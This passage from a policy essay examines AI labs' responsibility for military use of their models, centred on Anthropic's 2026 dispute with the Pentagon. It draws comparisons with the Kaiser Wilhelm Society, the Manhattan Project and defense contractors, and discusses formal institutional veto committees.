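The democratic argument also depends on voters being able to find out what their government did. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold its report on Minab until after the elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). It had still not released its findings by November 26. Voters could judge the war in general, but they had to judge this strike from leaks. That secrecy doesn't transfer the government's authority to Anthropic, but it makes it harder to dismiss a company's limits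 on the ground that the public already has control.

### Better a careful supplier than a careless one

The last defense is about competitors:

1. The military will use some AI model whatever this lab does.
2. A careful lab's model will cause less harm than a careless lab's.
3. The lab can remain careful while keeping the contract.

A lab that argues this way accepts that its choices affect what happens, so it is not guilty of irresponsible purity. It is making a prediction, which can be wrong.

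A good deal of evidence supports the first premise. For example, Palantir took over Project Maven, and the department replaced Claude. In June, while defending one of Elon Musk's data centers in a lawsuit, the Trump administration acknowledged using his company's AI in strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*). But a substitute may be worse or take months to install, so a refusal can still delay a use or make it less effective.

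The second premise depends on what the lab is careful about. Anthropic was the most restrictive of the four labs, and its model was available to the military on the day of the strike. Its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons did not cover a person approving a target from an old database. In June, Amodei reportedly denied that the use of AI in the strike had crossed Anthropic's red lines. That report, RT's *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*, comes from Russian state media, but the denial would fit what outsiders know of the contract.

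A lab or contractor could take a more useful precaution by offering AI features that prevent civilian harm even when militaries don't ask for them. One such feature would be a warning that blocks a target until someone has compared recent satellite images with old ones. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. By November Palantir had begun to emphasize civilian protection in its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). But these features help only if the customer is willing to use them, and if CNN's sources are right, officials ignored warnings that the targeting platform already contained.

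Events in 2026 counted most against the third premise. When Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits, the department shut it out. A lab that wants to stay may therefore have to give up the limits that made it the better choice. It can defend each concession by comparing itself with a less careful competitor, since there will usually be one. To use this defense honestly, a lab would have to decide in advance which concession would make it leave, and preferably tell someone outside the company.

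### When the maker cannot see the use

Amodei's statement that he did not know Claude's role may well be true, since Anthropic could not see what users asked the military version of Claude. But Anthropic chose to supply a model under those conditions. Its ignorance was a foreseeable result of the sale, so it does not fully excuse the company.

A company may not know how its model was used in a strike even if it wants to find out. It would show irresponsible purity if it treated the strike as none of its concern, or kept selling without trying to find out. Public reports don't establish how hard Anthropic tried. It also had little leverage by June, when it was suing the department that had the information.

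A maker that can't watch a model in use has to act mostly before the sale. It can test how the model handles outdated or contradictory intelligence and give the buyer the results. It can ask who will verify a target and how long that person will have. It can also make the sale conditional on a review of mistaken strikes, with the findings going to company staff who have security clearances. Lewis thinks whether anyone checks a decision afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made it. None of the labs' published terms requires such a check.

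The department might refuse these conditions, and a lab would then have to decide whether to sell anyway. It could explain either choice later. If it sold, saying that it could not have known would no longer be an adequate explanation, but saying that it had judged the benefits worth the risk of not knowing might be.

This responsibility is modest and would not replace the government's. Crootof considers private companies a structurally inadequate check on the military and wants the Pentagon to fix how it chooses targets. She also proposes ways to compensate civilians harmed by accidents, which would give the government a reason to investigate its mistakes. A lab can agree with her that the Pentagon bears most of the blame for the strike without concluding that suppliers bear none.

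### Formal vetoes in research institutions

Asking a lab to be more responsible may achieve little if nobody inside it has the power to stop a deal. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that ethics statements and impact assessments can even make matters worse, because institutions act as if completing the paperwork fulfills their responsibility. They want research institutions to create formal powers to veto the transfer and deployment of research.

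The veto could be used only in response to predefined triggers, including credible plans for military use, surveillance of marginalized groups and violations of international law. A committee would decide collectively, with an appeals procedure and protection against retaliation. Members of the communities most likely to suffer would have the same decision-making power as the technical experts. The committee could act when a university accepts military money, licenses a technology or enters a partnership. Universities could write such vetoes into their contracts, and funders could require them as a condition of grants.

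The closest precedent for a veto on military use is the institutional review board. After the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, was exposed in 1972, federal rules required researchers to get a board's approval before starting research on human subjects. An institution without a working board can lose federal funding. But, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge, the boards consider only risks to the people in a study. They have no authority over what others do with the results, which a veto on military use would have to control.

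The main objection is that a veto would only move the work elsewhere. Sahoo and colleagues recognize that institutions which hold back lose ground to those that don't, and they include this problem in a small mathematical model. An institution chooses a level of restraint, *r*, from 0 to 1, while its competitors' average restraint is *s*. With the default values, its payoff is:

0.8(1 − *r*)*s* + 0.3*r* − 0.6*r*²

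The first term is the advantage of taking military work, which is larger when competitors hold back. The second is the prestige of restraint, and the third is the burden of restraint. The institution does best by choosing *r* = (0.3 − 0.8*s*)/1.2, so if all institutions reason this way, they settle at a restraint of 0.15.

The same formula expresses the objection in numbers. If competitors raise their restraint from 0.15 to 0.3, the institution's best choice falls to 0.05, and if they reach 0.375 it falls to zero, because one group's restraint makes military work more profitable for everyone else. Sahoo and colleagues then set restraint under a veto equal to the level the veto enforces. This assumes that the veto binds every institution, which a skeptic doubts. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from data, but the reasoning agrees with what happened after Google left Maven.

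A veto might still be worthwhile. Only a few companies can train frontier models, so the military has fewer alternative suppliers than it did when universities gave up their weapons laboratories. Switching suppliers takes time, and a public veto forces the next supplier to explain why it accepted the work. An institution may also reasonably refuse to do work it considers wrong, even if a competitor will do it instead. But preventing the use altogether would require a limit on all suppliers, which only a government can impose.

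The proposal also fits universities better than the largest frontier labs, which don't depend on grants. A lab would have to create the committee voluntarily, as Turner asked Google to do with the much weaker review body he proposed, and its executives could presumably abolish it. The democratic argument applies here as well, because a committee that could halt the government's use of a system already in service would have the kind of power that Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting. A committee that only decides whether its own institution will take part in a project is exercising an ordinary right to decline.

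If Anthropic had had such a committee in November 2024, when it joined Palantir in offering Claude to defense agencies, the members could have asked who would check the targets and who would tell the company about mistakes. But they could not have found the outdated intelligence about a school in Minab. The military was responsible for correcting that intelligence, and an analyst had noticed the changes there years earlier.

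## How far the historical comparison holds

A formal veto matters most in an institution that would otherwise give way to its patrons. The historical case for expecting this of frontier labs has four premises:

1. Research bodies adapt to whoever supplies what they need.
2. They often offer to adapt before anyone orders them to, so formal independence does not prevent it.
3. States relax rules that obstruct their aims.
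4. Frontier labs resemble the historical research bodies in the ways that matter here.

If the premises are true, labs will tend to give up safety commitments that get in a government's way, often without an order. This is only a tendency, so Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 does not refute it. Ash thinks the idea of self-mobilization applies well beyond Nazi Germany, but writes only that such alliances "might take place in democracies", which is a weaker claim than the argument needs.

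### Private money

An obvious objection to the comparison is that AI labs are funded mainly by private capital. By 1954, American physicists could get grants from almost no one except defense agencies. The Pentagon's awards to AI labs, by contrast, were tiny compared with the largest labs' revenue. If research organizations adapt to whoever supplies what they need, AI labs should adapt mainly to investors and business customers.

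Private donors paid for most of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's first institutes, yet several institutes were working for the army by the 1920s. This is weak evidence that private funding fails to keep research institutes out of military work, because by then the Society depended more on the state than it had at its founding.

A better reply is that governments control things investors can't provide, such as permission to sell. When the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, private capital could not have put them back on the market. But a lab that changes its conduct to regain permission is obeying a regulator, which is different from courting a patron. In this one respect, the labs' position is closer to the Society's position in 1933, when officials could threaten to dissolve it, than to its position in 1938, when it was prospering.

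The objection also gives little reason to expect private money to protect safety commitments. A lab can weaken its commitments because it wants to please investors or keep up with competitors, without any state involvement. Anthropic mainly cited competition when it loosened its safety framework. Someone who looked only at the labs' dealings with governments could easily blame officials for changes that the market caused.

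### Offers and independence

The historical evidence is strongest on scientists' offers to the Nazi regime. Reinhard Rürup, one of the two historians who led the Max Planck Society's inquiry into its past, rejected the postwar claim that the regime had used science for its own ends. Heim and colleagues quote him as saying that "not a few researchers attempted to instrumentalize the political system". According to Ash, when German radio promoted "science in the service of the war" in 1939, some scientists whispered a joking reversal of the slogan, "war in the service of science".

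The labs' policy changes of 2024 and early 2025 fit this pattern, as far as outsiders can tell. A later example is harder to interpret. In April 2026, a month after suing the government, Anthropic announced a project to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. It also committed resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers, according to the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. No public record shows that anyone ordered Anthropic to do this, but the work was defensive, and the company is not known to have dropped any limit in exchange. A lab can therefore volunteer for a state's projects without weakening a safety commitment, so the argument needs evidence both that a lab volunteered and that it weakened a commitment.

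Formal independence also helped Anthropic more than the argument implies. It does not stop an institution from adapting, but it makes refusing easier. A government laboratory could not have refused the Secretary of War's terms, taken him to court and kept selling to everyone else.

### Which rules officials can relax

The Department of War's recent actions give the third premise some support. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers in areas such as testing and contracting are now "treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the board he created to remove them was to meet monthly.

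Civilian agencies may follow. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, has proposed a contract clause that would bar AI systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's "discretionary policies" (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*).

But Hegseth's board can waive only requirements that are not in a statute. Governments also add rules, as the National Institutes of Health did for recombinant DNA and California did for frontier AI. An agency tends to relax rules that obstruct its own work and that it can change, while another part of the same government may be tightening rules, so it is too broad to say that states relax rules that obstruct their aims.

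Courts, elections and the press also restrain officials in ways that had no equivalent in Nazi Germany. Judge Lin blocked the broadest orders against Anthropic within a month. That protection was limited because Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law. After the ruling, Emil Michael posted that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

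Public criticism worked faster on OpenAI, which amended its contract within days. According to Tillipman, the user boycott also helped make Claude the top app in Apple's App Store. Elections work much more slowly, because voters can only choose legislators who might later write rules for military AI.

Rival firms can take customers from a lab that gives in to the government too readily, as the boycott showed, but they also give the government someone else to buy from. Altman told OpenAI's staff that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want". Competition probably restrains a lab that wants to refuse the Pentagon more than it restrains the Pentagon.

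Democratic institutions may prevent atrocities and still leave plenty of room for scientists to accommodate the state in ordinary ways. The Cold War United States had independent courts, contested elections, a free press and many competing universities, yet its academic physicists came to depend on military money. Historians disagree about how much this dependence changed their research. But the worst of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's history, the research on murdered prisoners, does not carry over to a country where such constraints work.

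### How a lab differs from a research institute

Werner Köster's metals institute postponed general research and gave half its capacity to the Air Ministry. An AI lab, by contrast, can sell the military much the same model it sells to banks and schools, so military business may change the lab's terms of sale but hardly affect its research. A historian who looked only for redirected research, as Forman did in physics, could miss this change.

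A general-purpose product also makes it easier to accommodate the state. Köster needed laboratories, metals and years of work to become useful to the air force, while OpenAI opened its existing models to some military work by deleting a phrase from its usage policy.

Some of what the labs sell to the military is specialized. Since March 2025 the department has used a special version of Claude, and by January 2026 the usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The more a lab trains models for one customer, the more it resembles an institute doing commissioned research.

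The limits also have different sources. Law and professional custom restrained the Kaiser Wilhelm scientists, and the regime could suspend the legal protections itself. Labs write their own use restrictions, so a government can't remove them by changing a law and needs the lab's agreement. This makes offers and threats more useful to the government.

Whether a self-imposed limit lasts longer than a legal one depends on who runs the company. Anthropic said that removing its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Executives who believe that may resist pressure longer than scientists who were only obeying a law. But a company can drop its own rule without a legislative vote, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons after seven years.

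The fourth premise is only partly true. Labs have more money of their own and better legal protection than the institutes had, and they can accommodate a government without changing their research. The history still gives good reason to look for volunteered concessions and quiet exemptions as well as orders, but it does not show how common they will be.

### The cases historians chose to study

Historians have studied most closely the institutions that served criminal or wartime states, for good reasons that include the victims' claims and decades of denial by the Max Planck Society, the successor to the Kaiser Wilhelm Society. The Max Planck Society's research program on its predecessor concentrated on four subjects: the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's administration and postwar legacy, military research, agricultural research that served self-sufficiency, and research on race and heredity (Heim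 and colleagues led and edited some of this work). In most of these subjects, one would expect to find scientists serving the regime. An institute whose work interested no ministry would get less attention.

Suppose that governments support 100 research bodies and 10 of them do serious harm. If historians study nine of the harmful ones and nine of the other 90, half of the cases they study will be harmful. Someone who treated those cases as a fair sample would estimate the rate of serious harm at 50 percent, five times the true rate of 10 percent.

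A single well-documented case can still prove that something is possible. The Society's letters and accounts show that a respected research organization served a murderous state largely without orders, and they record the steps by which this happened. But one case can't establish how often state patronage leads to harm, or even whether it makes harm more likely than private patronage does.

To find out, researchers would have to choose their cases without knowing how they ended. They could list the research bodies that depended on a government in a given year and draw some at random. The sample would include weather services, crop stations and public health laboratories, in dictatorships and democracies, in war and peace. Researchers would also need to include bodies that refused the state's terms, and similar privately funded ones. For each body, they would record which limits it observed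 at the start and whether it later dropped, kept or tightened them. They would then give cases where patronage made scientists more careful, as with recombinant DNA, the same weight as cases where it corrupted them.

Mark Adams, Garland Allen and Sheila Weiss compared the Berlin anthropology institute with the Eugenics Record Office in the United States and a Soviet institute for medical genetics. Their study, cited by Heim and colleagues, helps to separate what was peculiar to the Nazi state from what was common in the field. But all three institutes worked on human heredity, so we can't generalize from them to research with less obvious political uses.

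The AI cases have a selection problem of their own. The public knows much about Anthropic's negotiations because they failed and ended up in court. Successful negotiations leave fewer public records, whether the lab gave in or the Pentagon did. A fair account would cover every frontier lab's dealings with armies, health agencies and testing institutes, including requests that the lab quietly declined. Even then, there would be too few labs to calculate a reliable rate. The four American labs also faced the same buyer and watched one another, so they are hardly independent cases.

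### The Manhattan Project

People who expect AI to transform warfare often compare it to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, comparisons to the Manhattan Project were rare in books during the Cold War and became more common only after the Soviet Union fell.

Martin and Halina wrote in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) that the bomb's builders already had the basic science and a clearly defined problem. The project also gathered leading experts in one effort, cost about $30 billion in today's money and drew urgency from the fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. AI funding has since reached that scale. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in a single share sale in November, though the money came from investors rather than a state.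 AI's experts still work for competing companies.

Martin and Halina do see one similarity, which is that scientists had little control over how others used their work. Physicists in Chicago urged the government in the Franck Report not to use the bomb militarily, but the government used it against two cities. The physicists had time to think about such questions because the main work had moved to other sites by 1943, according to an article on Portside. The move may also have made them easier to ignore. AI lab employees who want a say in how a model is used probably have the most influence before they finish it.

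This analogy implies that safety commitments would change suddenly, when the state takes control in an emergency. Rules on secrecy and theft would become stricter. Promises to publish risk reports or admit outside auditors would lapse, and the government would decide how the technology is used without negotiating over a company's terms. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society's history suggests a more gradual process, in which the institution keeps its independence and makes the concessions itself.

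A government takeover of AI companies would have precedents. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, the defense analyst Iskander Rehman recalls that Abraham Lincoln nationalized the telegraph network during the Civil War. Rehman thinks the United States could use the Defense Production Act to compel AI companies in a war with China. Hegseth threatened to use that law against Anthropic in peacetime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it. So far, though, the government has mostly bought from competing companies and has left them in charge of training.

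The Manhattan Project also suggests that restraint depends on what people believe about a rival. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, and their reason for hurrying disappeared when Germany surrendered. If AI is similar, labs would become more cautious once they felt safely ahead. Anthropic commits to something like this in its 2026 framework, which promises to delay a dangerous model if the company has a clear lead. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society, by contrast, moved closer to the Nazi regime after the threats against the Society had ended.

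### The ordinary defense contractor

The Pentagon's defenders prefer to compare Anthropic with established defense contractors. Wildeford describes their principle in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*: Raytheon does not choose the military's targets, and Lockheed Martin does not choose its missions. Lawfare reports that Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic" because a company was adding rules to those that Congress had passed. He also said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. No aircraft maker has that role, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

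If labs are ordinary contractors, their use restrictions should disappear, and Congress should decide what the military may do. *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues for legislation partly because one lab's refusal does not bind the lab that replaces it. *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Schneier on Security, 2026) also calls for new legal limits, and for stronger legal protections around government procurement.

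Promises about reliability, on the other hand, should get stronger, because a military buyer wants equipment that works and therefore writes specifications, tests the product and rejects failures. Neither the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's history nor the Manhattan Project gives much support for this prediction. The department does have each new Claude model tested before operational use, as the prediction implies, but Hegseth's description of testing barriers as operational risks counts against it.

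The contractor analogy also suggests that a written limit would rarely stop a disputed use in time. Tillipman explains that under a standard federal contract, a company usually has to keep performing during a dispute and seek money later. The "other transaction" agreements that the labs reportedly signed have no such default, so a lab has only the rights it negotiated.

This comparison fits the known terms of Google's and xAI's deals quite well. It fits Anthropic's treatment badly, because an ordinary contractor that declines a customer's terms loses little more than the sale. Before Hegseth acted, Rozenshtein noted that the government had issued only one exclusion order under the 2018 supply-chain law, against Acronis AG, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

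A model also differs from a fighter jet because its maker has to decide during training what it will refuse to do, and those decisions affect how the customer can use it. Even if a contract specifies the refusals the department wants, somebody at the lab still has to train them into the model and judge whether the result is safe.

Each comparison is most useful for a different period. The contractor analogy fits routine sales, and the Manhattan Project fits a possible emergency. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society is the most useful comparison for the period before either, when a lab is still deciding what to offer the state.

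### Evidence for and against self-mobilization

An observation helps us choose between explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the others. Labs would praise American leadership whether they were eager, frightened or looking for customers, so such praise is weak evidence for any one of these motives. The observations in this table are more useful.

| Observation | What it suggests | The record so far |
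|---|---|---|
| A lab drops a limit before any demand | For self-mobilization | OpenAI in 2024 and Google in 2025, though officials may have asked in private |
| A lab proposes military work nobody requested and loosens a limit to do it | Strongly for | No clear public case; Anthropic's Mythos project was defensive |
| A lab moves researchers from general problems to military ones | Strongly for | Labs make military versions of models, but staffing is secret |
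| A lab keeps a limit at a serious cost | Against | Anthropic's two prohibitions |
| A lab declines military work it had a good chance of getting | Against | Google left the drone-swarm contest |
| A lab drops a limit only after a threat | Against, since coercion explains it better | Google's 2026 deal might fit, but Google had loosened its rules earlier |
| A lab loosens a commitment for all its customers at once | Weakly against, since competition may explain it | Anthropic's 2026 safety framework |

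Anthropic's conduct is evidence both for and against the comparison. The terms it loosened before the dispute look like self-mobilization, and the limits it gave up at the department's request look like ordinary bargaining, but neither explains why it refused to drop the last two limits. An account that included only the refusal, or only the earlier changes, would misrepresent the company.

If the courts make Anthropic eligible for defense work again and it drops the two prohibitions before anyone asks it to, that would be strong evidence for self-mobilization. If it drops them under a new threat, the contract would change in the same way, but the comparison with the Kaiser Wilhelm Society would do little to explain why.
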